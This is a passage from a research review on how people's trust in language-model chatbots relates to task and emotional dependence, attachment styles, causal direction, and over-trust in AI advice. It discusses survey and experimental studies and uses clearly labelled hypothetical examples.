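Kadambi and colleagues did not measure dependence, and people can feel close to a chatbot for a few minutes without needing it. They asked about trust in a single question, which left participants to decide what the word meant. Most probably took it to mean "reliable", since the exchanges were short and the chatbot sometimes gave deliberately poor answers. Trust questionnaires may have the same problem. If emotional dependence grows out of closeness, and people asked about trust think mainly of competence, then a general trust score will capture only part of what leads to emotional dependence. That might be one reason PT-LLM-8,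 which has no item on benevolence, predicted the British relationship scores less well than the instrumental ones.

The experiment did not vary whether the chatbot seemed discreet or judgmental. Lin and Hou (2026), in *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students*, interviewed seven undergraduates about ChatGPT and found that they valued it as a non-judgmental, low-stakes place to talk about feelings. Seven interviews can't show how common this is, but they suggest how someone could come to need these conversations without ever trusting the chatbot very much. Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, and a person who tells a chatbot what they would never tell a friend may do so because they feel less vulnerable with it. The chatbot won't repeat what they said to people they know or cut off contact, although the company behind it may store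 what they type.

Fang and colleagues could test some of this with data they already have, by entering cognitive and affective trust as separate predictors. If only affective trust predicted emotional dependence, making a chatbot more accurate might barely change how much people need it for comfort. If cognitive trust predicted it too, people might start using a chatbot for advice and keep using it for company.

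### Trust in real companion chats

In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of trust and dependence in what people write to chatbots. They used chat histories that users of Replika and Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, had donated to an earlier study. After removing those that were only role play, they had 114 transcripts from 110 adults.

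From earlier research, they drew up a list of 14 behaviours that might indicate emotional over-reliance and another of 35 kinds of harm. Three to five people independently read each transcript and labelled each of the user's messages, and the team kept a label if most of the readers agreed on it. One of the behaviours is **parasocial trust**, which here means treating the chatbot's advice or opinions as a credible guide to one's own life. "Parasocial" usually describes one-sided relationships, such as a viewer's with a television presenter. The table shows the five most common behaviours.

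| Behaviour | Times labelled | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing details of private life | 608 | 35 |
| Treating the chatbot as a genuine companion | 457 | 58 |
| Parasocial trust | 201 | 22 |
| Emotional dependence | 178 | 16 |
| Letting the chatbot judge one's feelings or personal decisions | 87 | 13 |

At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63% of the transcripts but in only about 10% of users' messages. Five transcripts contained 61% of the labelled messages, so message totals mostly reflect a few very involved users. Transcript counts better show how common each behaviour was. By that count, about one donor in five showed parasocial trust and one in seven showed emotional dependence.

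Both labels cover more than their names suggest. Asking for personal advice counts as parasocial trust, even if the user ignores the answer. Telling the chatbot that it has made one feel better counts as emotional dependence, even if the user could easily have done without the chatbot. Fang and colleagues, by contrast, asked directly about distress.

Nguyen and colleagues found harm in 12 transcripts. Parasocial trust coincided with a harm label 21 times, and in 11 of those cases the harm was "dependency". This is weaker evidence that trust and dependence go together than it may seem, because the definitions make some overlap almost inevitable. "Dependency" includes relying on the chatbot for guidance and decisions, and asking it for guidance counts as parasocial trust. In one conversation, a man asks whether he should just go on living as before. The paper uses his message, lightly paraphrased,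 as an example both of parasocial trust with dependency and of letting the chatbot judge with dependency. The 11 cases also come from at most six people, because the "dependency" label appeared in only six transcripts.

The paper doesn't say how many transcripts contained both parasocial trust and emotional dependence, which would be a more useful figure. If the two were unrelated, about three transcripts would contain both by chance (22 × 16 ÷ 114). The paper quotes three users under both headings, so the real number is probably at least three, and it could be as high as 16. Even 16 would be hard to interpret, because someone who writes thousands of messages is more likely to receive any given label than someone who writes ten. A fair test would compare users who wrote about the same amount.

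The transcripts also provide little evidence about which came first. Of the 63 donors whose messages had usable dates, half had histories that covered no more than two or three hours. People who donate their chats may differ from other users, and a user can trust a chatbot completely without writing anything that shows it.

Still, conversations can show what questionnaires miss. One woman talked to a chatbot called Lexa about her family, thanked it for the relief and kept bringing it new problems. Lexa had encouraged her to talk to other people, and she said that doing so had helped. Trusting the chatbot's advice seems to have led her to turn to her friends, even as she kept relying on it for comfort.

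### Anxious and avoidant users

People also differ in what they expect from anyone they are close to. Psychologists call this pattern an **attachment style** and often describe it with two scores. Attachment anxiety is worry about rejection or abandonment, and attachment avoidance is discomfort with closeness and needing others. People who score low on both are called secure. These styles describe relationships between people, so someone can have an anxious style without being attached to any chatbot.

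Zapf, Yankouskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Attached to the Algorithm*, gave the LLM-D12 and a questionnaire on attachment styles to 515 university staff and students who had used a language model. People high in avoidance scored highest on instrumental dependency, and those who were also anxious scored slightly higher than those who were not. Relationship dependency rose step by step from the secure group to those who were both anxious and avoidant. Younger adults scored higher on relationship dependency but not on instrumental dependency.

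People who dislike needing others lean most on a model for tasks, perhaps because asking a model means not having to ask a colleague. If so, some task dependence reflects unease about people more than trust in the machine. Zapf and colleagues also found that people who talked with God several times a day scored lower on relying on a model for decisions and on treating it as a companion. They may have less need of another confidant, though very religious people probably differ from others in many ways that affect how they use technology.

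Other studies link anxious attachment in particular to emotional use. *Attachment, Anthropomorphism and Usage Frequency in the context of Relational Dependence*, a student thesis from Dublin Business School, found that anxious attachment predicted relational dependence among 149 frequent users (standardised coefficient 0.24), and that seeing the model as human-like predicted it more strongly (0.33). PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* covers research by Shupeng Heng and Ziwan Zhang in which emotional attachment to the AI statistically accounted for part of the link between anxious attachment and problematic use. This is consistent with anxious people bonding with a chatbot and then losing control of their use, but the statistical result doesn't establish that order.

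Fang and colleagues found no clear link between attachment and emotional dependence (0.04, with a standard error of 0.04), possibly because their measure added together comfort with closeness, confidence in other people and worry about being abandoned. A secure person scores high on the first two and low on the third, while an anxious person may do the opposite, so both can end up with the same total. A separate score for worry about abandonment would test the link better.

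Attachment style also affects whether users are right to trust a chatbot with what they write. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?*, warn that people may reveal their attachment style through how they talk to a chatbot, even when they only want help with homework. They argue that designers and policymakers should treat anxiously attached people as a vulnerable group. A company that could identify these users could protect them better, or use their fear of rejection to keep them talking.

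### Trusting less and depending more

Anxious attachment suggests how people who trust a chatbot less could depend on it more. *Attachment-Mediated Dependency Framework* (2026) describes anxiously attached people as seeking closeness more than others do while also watching for threats to the relationship. Seeking closeness would draw them to a chatbot, even though watching for threats would make them doubt it.

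Imagine that Daniel's girlfriend hasn't replied to his message since lunch. He asks a chatbot whether she is losing interest, and it tells him she is probably busy. He feels better for ten minutes, until it occurs to him that the chatbot would say that to anyone. He asks again with more detail, and an hour later he asks a third time. He keeps coming back because he doubts the answers. If he had trusted the chatbot more, he might have stopped after the first reply.

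One of the Replika and Character.AI users studied by Nguyen and colleagues behaved a little like this. She treated her chatbot as a romantic partner, told it that it no longer seemed to care whether she came back, and kept talking to it. The team found 27 messages expressing fear or grief about losing a chatbot, all in just two transcripts. They did not measure anyone's attachment style, so these users may not have been anxious in their other relationships.

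Daniel may also trust the chatbot more than he trusts his friends. Suppose he rates his trust in the chatbot at 4 out of 10 and in his friends at 3, because he expects them to tire of him. A secure person might give the chatbot 6 and their friends 8. Daniel trusts the chatbot less than the secure person does, but he is the one who turns to it when he is upset. A survey that measured only trust in AI would miss the reason, which is that he trusts his friends even less. Daniel might also doubt that the chatbot is accurate while feeling quite sure that it won't leave him.

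If many users are like Daniel, the usual surveys would understate how closely trust and dependence are linked among equally anxious people. Suppose that trust and emotional dependence correlate at 0.2, and that anxiety correlates at −0.2 with trust and 0.3 with dependence. Controlling for anxiety raises the standardised coefficient for trust to (0.2 + 0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (1 − 0.2²), or about 0.27. The coefficient rises because anxiety pushes trust and dependence in opposite directions, whereas a control usually shrinks a coefficient, as hours of use did in the earlier example.

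These numbers are invented, and the studies of attachment described here don't show whether anxious users trust chatbots less. To find out, researchers could measure users' attachment anxiety and their trust in a chatbot and in their friends, then follow their conversations for a few weeks. If the account is right, anxious users should often ask for the same reassurance again soon after doubting an answer. The gap between their trust in the chatbot and in their friends should also predict dependence better than trust in the chatbot alone.

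## Whether trust causes dependence

Trusting a language model may make people depend on it, but the evidence does not establish this. People may instead come to trust a model because they already need it, which also fits the evidence. Experiments show that a chatbot's manner can make people more attached to it, but they have not shown that trust is the reason.

Trust causes dependence if raising a person's trust, and changing nothing else, would make them more dependent later. The argument that it does has four premises:

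1. People who trust a model more also depend on it more.
2. The questionnaires for trust and dependence measure different things.
3. No third factor explains the link.
4. Trust comes before dependence.

The link itself is the best supported of these, since most of the surveys found it for task dependence and Fang and colleagues found a smaller one for emotional dependence. The Arab survey was the exception, but a survey can miss a real effect if the people who trust a model least have other reasons to need it, as Daniel did.

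### Two questionnaires in one sitting

The overlap between the LLM-D12 statements and trust could explain part of the link, but probably not all of it. Zhu and colleagues found the strongest correlation, 0.60, and people could agree with that study's statement about finding tasks harder without AI even if they didn't trust AI.

Answering everything at once also lets a person's mood or answering habits affect both scores. Researchers often check for this with Harman's test, which looks for a single factor behind all the answers. By convention, a factor that explains more than half of the variance is a warning sign. The strongest factor in the Chinese data explained 47%, close to that threshold, so Zhu and colleagues also compared two models on an index where 1 means a perfect fit. A model with four separate attitudes scored 0.99, compared with 0.49 for a model with only one. The students were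 clearly not expressing one general attitude, but four real attitudes plus a shared answering habit could produce much the same figures. Neither check shows whether trust or dependence came first.

The good fit of the team's causal model can't establish the direction either. The model connects four scores (empowerment, threat, trust and dependence), which have six correlations among them. It also has six adjustable numbers, one for each of its five arrows and one for the correlation between empowerment and threat, so it can reproduce the six correlations exactly, whatever they are. It would fit equally well with the arrow between trust and dependence reversed.

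### Usefulness, enthusiasm and loneliness

A student who finds AI useful may trust it for that reason and depend on it for the same reason, even if trust does nothing. The Chinese correlations show how much of the link this might explain. Trust and dependence correlated at 0.602, empowerment and trust at 0.532, and empowerment and dependence at 0.446. The partial correlation, which is the correlation between trust and dependence among students who feel equally empowered, is

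(0.602 − 0.532 × 0.446) ÷ √[(1 − 0.532²) × (1 − 0.446²)] = 0.365 ÷ 0.758 ≈ 0.48

Shared variance falls from 36% to 23%. Holding students' worries about AI constant as well lowers it to about 16%, a correlation of about 0.40. These two attitudes could therefore explain just over half of the shared variance.

If feeling empowered raises both trust and dependence, then 0.602 is too high an estimate of trust's effect on dependence. If trusting AI makes students feel empowered, and that in turn raises dependence, then controlling for empowerment leaves out part of trust's effect.

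An unmeasured factor could explain the entire link between trust and dependence if it correlated strongly enough with both. If it correlated equally with each, that correlation would have to be the square root of the correlation between trust and dependence. For the Chinese students that is √0.602, or about 0.78, and few attitudes are so closely tied to both. For a link of 0.25, about the size of the Spanish one after controls, 0.5 would be enough. General enthusiasm for AI could plausibly correlate that strongly with both. The surveys that used the LLM-D12 did control for acceptance of AI, but they measured it with only two statements, and a short questionnaire usually captures an attitude imperfectly.

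*The AI Adaptation Gap in Higher Education* (2026) surveyed 1,254 university students and staff. People who found AI more useful trusted it more (standardised coefficient 0.40) and used it more intensively (0.32). Once the researchers held usefulness, competence with AI and several other factors constant, trust was only weakly linked to use (0.11). Intensive use isn't the same as dependence, but surveys that leave out usefulness probably overstate the effect of trust itself.

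Loneliness is a less likely explanation for the link. It could well make people more emotionally dependent, but it would also have to be related to trust, and Fang and colleagues found no clear link between trust and loneliness. Trust still predicted emotional dependence when they controlled for how lonely people were at the start. Frequency of use doesn't seem to explain the link among the Chinese students either, because trust predicted dependence within each group of students who used AI about equally often.

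Comparing people with themselves controls for many third factors. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) showed 56 engineering students seven short videos each. Each video came with a question about the order of events and an answer presented as an AI's. After each answer, the students rated their trust from 0 to 4. They then chose whether, on a similar task, they would refuse the AI's help, use it but check the result, or hand over the task completely. When a student's trust was one point above their own average, the odds that they would choose to hand over more were about 15 times as high.

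A student's loneliness or enthusiasm about AI stays the same across all seven videos, so these traits can't explain why the same student would hand over more after one answer than after another. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a study of AI financial advice, also found that people relied more on advice when they trusted it more than usual (0.53). But the advice varied, and people trusted it more when they judged it to be better, which is also a good reason to rely on it. Both studies concern reliance on particular answers, not dependence.

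### Trusting what one already needs

People sometimes start using a model out of curiosity or because an employer insists, and may come to trust it only after it does well. Some researchers nevertheless assume that trust comes first. For example, *Are students dependent on AI in writing courses?* describes trust as a prerequisite of reliance, which is too strong.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that using a chatbot can improve people's opinion of it. In the study, 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Their ratings of its competence rose by about 0.14 points per session, or a little over half a point from the first day to the last. They also felt closer to it and became more willing to take its advice. The researchers set the schedule, so a rising opinion of the chatbot can't have caused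 the daily use. But the study had no comparison group that went without a chatbot, so it is hard to rule out that people's answers shifted because they kept answering the same questions.

Trust can rise within one sitting. In *Authorship Drift* (2026), 302 people wrote with a language model, and their trust rose by an average of 0.11 points on a 7-point scale with each exchange.

People may also come to trust a model because they already depend on it. For example, a translator might no longer be able to meet her deadlines without a model. If she doubted its translations, she would have to admit that she was sending clients work she couldn't vouch for. She might decide that the translations are good because that is more comfortable. Psychologists call this kind of adjustment reducing cognitive dissonance.

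If people rate a chatbot after following its advice, they may rate it highly to justify their decision, which can look like an effect of trust. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) gave 407 people in the UK a fictional decision about flood barriers. Experts recommended a budget for the project's risks, and a chatbot then argued that they had exaggerated those risks. More than half of the people who had first approved the budget changed their minds. People who rated the chatbot as more competent were more likely to reject the budget (0.21), but they gave these ratings after deciding, and those who rejected it may have been justifying their choice to overrule the experts. The statistical model fitted the data extremely well, but the researchers accept that the order of the questions prevents them from calling trust the mechanism.

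*Anthropomorphism, dependency, and trust in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats trust as the outcome and dependency as something that shapes it. People who saw the AI as more human-like trusted it more, and this link was stronger among more dependent users. People who worried more about privacy trusted it less, but this link was weaker among more dependent users. This fits the idea that people who need a chatbot give more weight to its friendly manner and less to reasons for caution.

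However, the result shows only that the links differ between more and less dependent people, not that dependence came first. As with Rizvi and colleagues' product term, the same pattern could also mean that human-likeness changes how closely dependence and trust go together. Or people who care little about privacy may both trust chatbots more easily and let themselves become dependent.

Trust may cause dependence even if dependence also causes trust. The translator had to be willing to rely on the model's work, at least for small jobs, before she could come to need it. Her later need may have made her trust it with bigger jobs.

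### The proposed loop

People who worry about AI dependence often assume a feedback loop. Suppose the chatbot answers Ruth's first few questions about contracts correctly. She trusts it more, so she stops reading the clauses herself. It then misreads one, but the publisher never invokes that clause, so she never finds out. She trusts the chatbot even more because, as far as she knows, it has always been right. After two years she is out of practice at reading contracts and feels uneasy about signing one without the chatbot, so she uses it more and gets even less practice.

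In their master's thesis, *Smarter tools, weaker minds?*, Babu and Sebastian (2026) similarly propose that trust leads to reliance, which then leads to less checking and learning. In their survey of 420 young people, those with higher trust also reported more reliance and less critical evaluation. These results fit the proposal but don't show which came first.

The first step, from trust to fewer checks, is not certain. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) notes that earlier research had not directly tested it in everyday chatbot use, where people rephrase questions and combine answers instead of accepting or rejecting a single recommendation. In Chiatti and colleagues' study, trust did go with less checking. Students who gave the highest trust rating chose to hand over the task completely 42% of the time, compared with 12% at the next rating down. But even those who gave the highest rating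 said they would check the result 58% of the time.

Those students also became more likely to hand over tasks as the session went on, even at the same level of trust. The odds rose by about 22% with each video, which would roughly triple them by the seventh. Habit, tiredness or growing familiarity could explain this. Some of the students saw the videos in a fixed order, so part of the rise may be due to which videos came last. If habit explains it, people may check less over time even if their trust doesn't increase.

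People who check fewer answers find fewer errors, but whether this raises their trust depends on how they estimate the error rate. Suppose a model gets 10 of every 100 answers wrong. A user who checks 50 at random finds about five errors, and one who checks 10 finds about one. If both assume that every unchecked answer was right, the first will estimate an error rate of about 5% and the second about 1%. If they count only the answers they checked, both will estimate about 10%, and checking less won't mislead them. Users also discover some errors without checking, such as when a program crashes or they arrive at a museum and find it closed, and their trust then falls.

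The last steps, from less practice to more need, don't require trust. The insurance clerk lost practice at starting letters because her employer made her use a model she distrusted. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* cites findings that people persist less when they work on problems alone after working with a model, and that some feel uncomfortable or less capable when AI tools are unavailable. These are signs that handing over work can make people need a model more, whatever their reason for doing so.

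One result from *Authorship Drift* fits the loop poorly. Writers' confidence in their own ability fell by an average of about 0.12 points with each exchange, as the loop would predict, but it fell less among those who trusted the model more. Perhaps they felt they were getting better at writing with it, or perhaps confident people are also more trusting. More than half of the writers showed no real change in confidence, so the average fall came from a minority.

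Even if every step in the loop is real, trust can level off. Suppose an extra point of trust leads, through fewer checks, to a further 0.3 points, which lead to another 0.09, and so on. The total increase is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or about 1.4 points. Trust would keep climbing only if each extra point led to at least one more. Most people who use a model every day are only mildly dependent, which suggests that the loop is usually weak or that discovered errors keep interrupting it.

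### Following the same people over time

When researchers measure the same people repeatedly, they usually test which change came first with a cross-lagged panel model. It uses two equations (leaving out constants):

dependence now = *a* × dependence before + *b* × trust before

trust now = *c* × trust before + *d* × dependence before

If *b* is positive, people who trusted the model more became more dependent than others who had started out equally dependent. If *d* is positive, people who were more dependent came to trust it more than others who had started out equally trusting. If the loop exists, both should be positive.

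Stable differences between people can distort these numbers. Someone who loves new technology may score high on both trust and dependence every time, which can look like an effect of one on the other. *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations* (Usami, 2022) discusses a version called the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model, which separates each person's usual level from their ups and downs. If a woman usually rates her trust at 6 but rates it at 8 in March, the model tests whether she is more dependent than usual in April.

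A random-intercept analysis needs many participants. *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026) followed 24 people through repeated sessions with an AI, and the paper says this analysis would have needed a larger sample. It tested 20 possible effects of one measure on a later one, so about one would look significant by chance alone.

In *Testing a dynamic model of trust in AI*, Yamamoto, Xu and colleagues (2025) surveyed US employees three times. They separated cognitive and affective trust from calculative trust, which comes from weighing benefits against drawbacks. Calculative trust predicted later cognitive trust, which predicted later affective trust, and the same links held in reverse. If this applies to chatbots, someone who starts by trusting one with spreadsheets might later feel that it cares about them. The study measured critical thinking about AI rather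 than dependence. Neither cognitive nor affective trust predicted critical thinking, which is some evidence against the idea that people who trust AI stop scrutinising it.

Research on loneliness shows why it is worth testing both directions. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. Loneliness may have led people to seek company from chatbots, which may then have made them lonelier. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers that also found links in both directions.

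The time between measurements also affects what a study can detect. Trust can change within minutes, as it did among the writers, while getting out of practice at a skill probably takes months. A five-day study could therefore miss the effect of trust on dependence, and a yearly survey could miss most of the changes in trust. Even a well-timed study can't rule out a third factor that changes during the study, such as a demanding new job.

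### Changing the chatbot

An experiment can rule out such factors by assigning people to different chatbots at random. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did this with 2,028 UK adults and five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta. The coldest version was formal and avoided any relationship. The warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and tried to befriend the user. The researchers created the versions by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal calculations or subtracting it, which let them control precisely how warm each version was. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

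The table shows how much higher people scored, on scales from 0 to 100, with the relationship-seeking versions than with the relationship-avoiding ones.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations had ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Reliance (acting on its advice, wanting to consult it between sessions) | +2.7 |
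| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Finding the AI helpful | no clear difference |

A chatbot's manner can therefore cause some attachment. The effects were modest, and largest for moderately friendly versions, since people reacted against the warmest one. In a test of behaviour at the end, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, but on average the relationship-seeking versions didn't clearly raise that share.

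Kirk and colleagues measured attachment, not trust, so it is unclear whether the friendlier versions increased attachment by increasing trust. People didn't find those versions more helpful, which suggests that they became more attached without thinking the AI more competent. They did feel better understood, so affective trust is a more likely cause. Yet over the month the feeling of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week, while sadness at the end of the week's conversations rose by 1.9. If affective trust rises and falls with the feeling of being understood, it shrank while attachment grew. But much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when the study was ending and participants were about to lose access, which may partly explain it.

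In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 470 US adults to watch either no video or a five-minute video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The companion video led people to attribute more thoughts and feelings to models, but it didn't make them trust models more. People who saw it rated their trust in models' outputs at 4.31 out of 7, compared with 4.77 for those who saw the tool video.

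In a follow-up, 604 other people answered difficult factual questions with the help of a model's responses, half of which were wrong. They gave the same answer as the model 77% of the time after the companion video and 74% after the tool video, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who had seen the machine video were more wary than the others when a response contradicted itself.

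The experiment can't rule out an effect of trust on reliance, because the videos changed trust too little. The 0.46-point gap in trust is about 0.4 standard deviations. If raising trust by one standard deviation raised agreement with the model by 0.3 standard deviations, a sizeable effect, the gap would change agreement by only 0.12 standard deviations, or about two percentage points. With 150 people per video, the experiment would usually miss a difference that small.

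Other experiments have the same difficulty. Yazan and colleagues randomly varied whether the chatbot was warm and whether it tailored its explanations to people's jobs and hobbies. Neither change clearly affected trust, so the experiment could hardly show what happens when trust changes. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that breaks a model's answers about research papers into separate claims and shows the evidence for each. People trusted the model less when they used the interface, but they didn't rely on the model significantly less. *PaperTrail* gives several possible reasons, including that some participants had too little time to edit the answers much.

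### A study that could decide the matter

A better experiment would change trust substantially and then wait long enough for dependence to develop. Researchers could recruit people who have just begun to use a model at work and show half of them a truthful, regularly updated record of its mistakes on tasks like theirs. People tend to overestimate how accurate models are, so this record should lower their trust. Lowering trust this way would be easier to defend ethically than trying to make people more trusting.

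Studies should measure trust before the behaviour it is meant to explain. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) does this by comparing people's trust at the end of one problem with whether they accept the AI's advice on the next. Researchers studying dependence could take the model away for a fortnight after six months and record how much work people finished and how uneasy they felt. Measuring dependence this way would avoid the overlap between trust and dependence questionnaires.

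If the record lowered trust by 0.5 standard deviations and dependence by 0.1, the implied effect would be 0.1 ÷ 0.5, or 0.2 standard deviations of dependence for each standard deviation of trust. This assumes that the record affects dependence only through trust, but the record might also teach people how to do the tasks themselves. To check this, a third group could receive something different that also lowers trust, such as a list of the model's failures on unrelated tasks. If both approaches implied about the same effect per standard deviation of trust, trust would be more likely to be responsible.

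The study would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation, it would need about 1,570 people per group. Controlling for people's dependence at the start would cut that to about 800 per group, if it correlated at 0.7 with their dependence at the end. Three groups would then need about 2,400 people, slightly more than Kirk and colleagues recruited.

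Testing the reverse direction would take another randomised group that works without the model one day a week, so that its members don't come to need it. They would use the model for different tasks on the other days, so that they don't also discover its mistakes by working alone. If they ended up both less dependent and less trusting than people who used it every day, dependence would be increasing trust. If lowering trust reduced dependence but preventing dependence left trust unchanged, trust would be the cause. Effects in both directions would support the loop. If changing either one didn't affect the other, the correlation in the surveys would more likely come from a third factor or from the questionnaires themselves.

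## Over-trust in AI advice

Trust can lead people to act on a language model's wrong answers, whether or not it makes them dependent on the model. The risk depends on how their trust compares with the model's reliability. Over-trust is how much a person overestimates a system's reliability. If Ruth expects a chatbot to get 95% of her contract questions right and it gets 80% right, she over-trusts it by 15 percentage points. If it got 98% right, her estimate would be slightly too low.

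### Why a high trust score doesn't reveal over-trust

A trust questionnaire measures how much someone trusts a model, but not how reliable the model is for their task. Suppose two people each score 25 out of 30 on De Duro and colleagues' Trust-In-LLMs Index. A shopkeeper uses a recent model to tidy up emails, which it does almost perfectly. A retired teacher asks an outdated model which medicines are safe to combine, and it is often wrong. Only the teacher over-trusts the model, but the scores don't show this difference.

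In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. They conclude that researchers can't tell from trust ratings whether people rely on a system appropriately, which means accepting its correct advice and rejecting its incorrect advice. People may report high trust in a system simply because it tends to agree with them.

Asking people what percentage of answers they expect to be right would help, but an average can hide large errors. Suppose Ruth expects 80% accuracy on everything. She asks a chatbot 20 questions about invoices and 10 about contracts, and it gets 19 of the invoice questions and 5 of the contract questions right. Her estimate is correct overall, since 24 out of 30 is 80%, but she over-trusts the chatbot by 30 points on contracts, where mistakes do her the most harm.

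Actual reliability also depends on the user. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave about 1,300 people in the UK invented medical cases to work through. Given the full case, the language models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who consulted the same models named one in barely a third of cases, partly because they left out important details when describing the symptoms. The study used older models, but newer ones can't use symptoms that nobody mentions either. Someone who reads that a chatbot scores 95% on medical cases and expects the same accuracy in their own conversations may therefore over-trust it, even though the published figure is correct.

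### Counting changes of mind

Researchers can also measure what people do with advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have each person answer a question alone, see the AI's answer and then answer again. They count only the questions on which the person and the AI disagreed at first and one of them was right. This gives two fractions:

**relative AI reliance** = times the person switched to the AI's right answer ÷ times the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

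**relative self-reliance** = times the person kept their own right answer ÷ times the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

A perfect judge of advice would score 1 on both AI reliance and self-reliance. Someone who always follows the AI scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse, so neither fraction is very informative on its own.

Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases of agreement because nobody can tell whether the AI influenced a person who already had the same answer. An older method counts every wrong final answer that matches wrong advice as over-reliance, including mistakes that people would have made anyway. But their newer method omits the harm done when a person is wrong, sees the AI agree and therefore doesn't look the answer up. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used the older method and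 ten the newer one, so rates of over-reliance can't be compared between the two groups.

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 199 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Without explanations, people kept their own right answer 72% of the time when the AI was wrong, which the researchers took as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But people switched to the AI's answer about 30% of the time when it was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong, so they could hardly tell right advice from wrong and kept their right answers mainly because they seldom switched.

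When the AI highlighted the words behind its judgement, people switched to right answers 39% of the time and to wrong ones 31% of the time. Average trust was almost the same with and without the highlighting (4.40 and 4.45 out of 7), so a trust questionnaire alone would not have detected the change in how people used the advice.

Their reluctance to switch was also reasonable. The AI was normally right about 86% of the time, but the researchers had picked a set of reviews on which it was right exactly half the time, which is no better than chance when there are only two possible answers.

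### One hundred questions

Suppose Ruth answers 100 yes-or-no questions about contracts, first alone and then with a chatbot's answers. She gets 60 right alone, and the chatbot gets 80 right. When they disagree, she switches to the chatbot's answer 90% of the time if it is right and 70% of the time if it is wrong, so her relative AI reliance is 0.9 and her relative self-reliance is 0.3. A year later, a new model gets 95 right, but Ruth's knowledge and habits haven't changed.

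| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | 58 |
| Only the chatbot right | 30 | 37 |
| Only Ruth right | 10 | 2 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 3 |
| Ruth's right answers after advice | 80 | about 92 |
| Accuracy Ruth expects of the chatbot | 95% | 95% |
| Over-trust | 15 points | none |

With the older model, Ruth finishes with 50 + 27 + 3 = 80 right answers. By following the advice, she corrected 27 mistakes and gave up 7 right answers. She did much better than she would have on her own, despite over-trusting the chatbot. But she would also have scored 80 by copying all its answers, so trying to judge the advice didn't improve her score. If she had always known whether to believe the chatbot or herself, she would have scored 90.

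With the newer model, her over-trust disappears even though she has learned nothing. She now loses more by resisting the chatbot than by following it, because she rejects about four of its right answers and keeps only about one right answer of her own. Schemmer and colleagues note that when errors are random and people can't detect them, the best policy is to always follow the better performer. A person who always followed a better-performing chatbot would have a relative self-reliance of 0, which looks very bad even though the policy is sensible.

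Ruth still depends on the chatbot, however. If she felt uneasy about signing a contract without the older model, she probably feels uneasy about signing one without the newer model. Losing the chatbot would also lower her score more than before. An outage would cut her score from 80 to 60 with the older model, and from 92 to 60 with the newer one. If she had fallen out of practice and could now get only 50 right alone, she would get 42 fewer right during an outage.

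### How trust and dependence combine

Since either can change without the other, people can be in any of four situations:

| | Low dependence | High dependence |
|---|---|---|
| **Calibrated trust** | Occasional errors that the user has allowed for | Trouble if the service fails, changes or becomes expensive, and loss of skill |
| **Excessive trust** | A single unchecked mistake, which may be serious | Repeated mistakes, with fewer ways to notice or repair them |

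People who depend little on chatbots can still be harmed by trusting a bad answer. A man who uses a chatbot twice a year would score near the bottom of any dependence questionnaire, and campaigns aimed at heavy users would not reach him. But he could end up in hospital if he asks whether he can take two medicines together, believes a wrong reply and doesn't ask a pharmacist.

A man who writes emails with a model's help after a stroke may already know exactly how often it misunderstands him, in which case better-calibrated trust would not help him. He needs the service to stay available and affordable, or another he can switch to.

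The combination of excessive trust and high dependence is the most worrying because each can hide or worsen the effects of the other. A bookkeeper who believes that a model never mishandles sales tax might let it prepare every return for three years. An error in the first return would recur in the later ones, and by the time a tax inspector found it, the bookkeeper might not remember how to redo the returns herself. Over-trust and dependence may also increase each other, though the evidence for this is weak.

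The table leaves out people who trust a model too little. Daniel, who repeatedly asks a chatbot whether his girlfriend is losing interest, may doubt every reply and still need the next one. Others lose out by ignoring good advice, as Ruth did when she rejected correct answers from the newer model.

### Whether trusting users follow wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how people respond to wrong answers from a chatbot. They used seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

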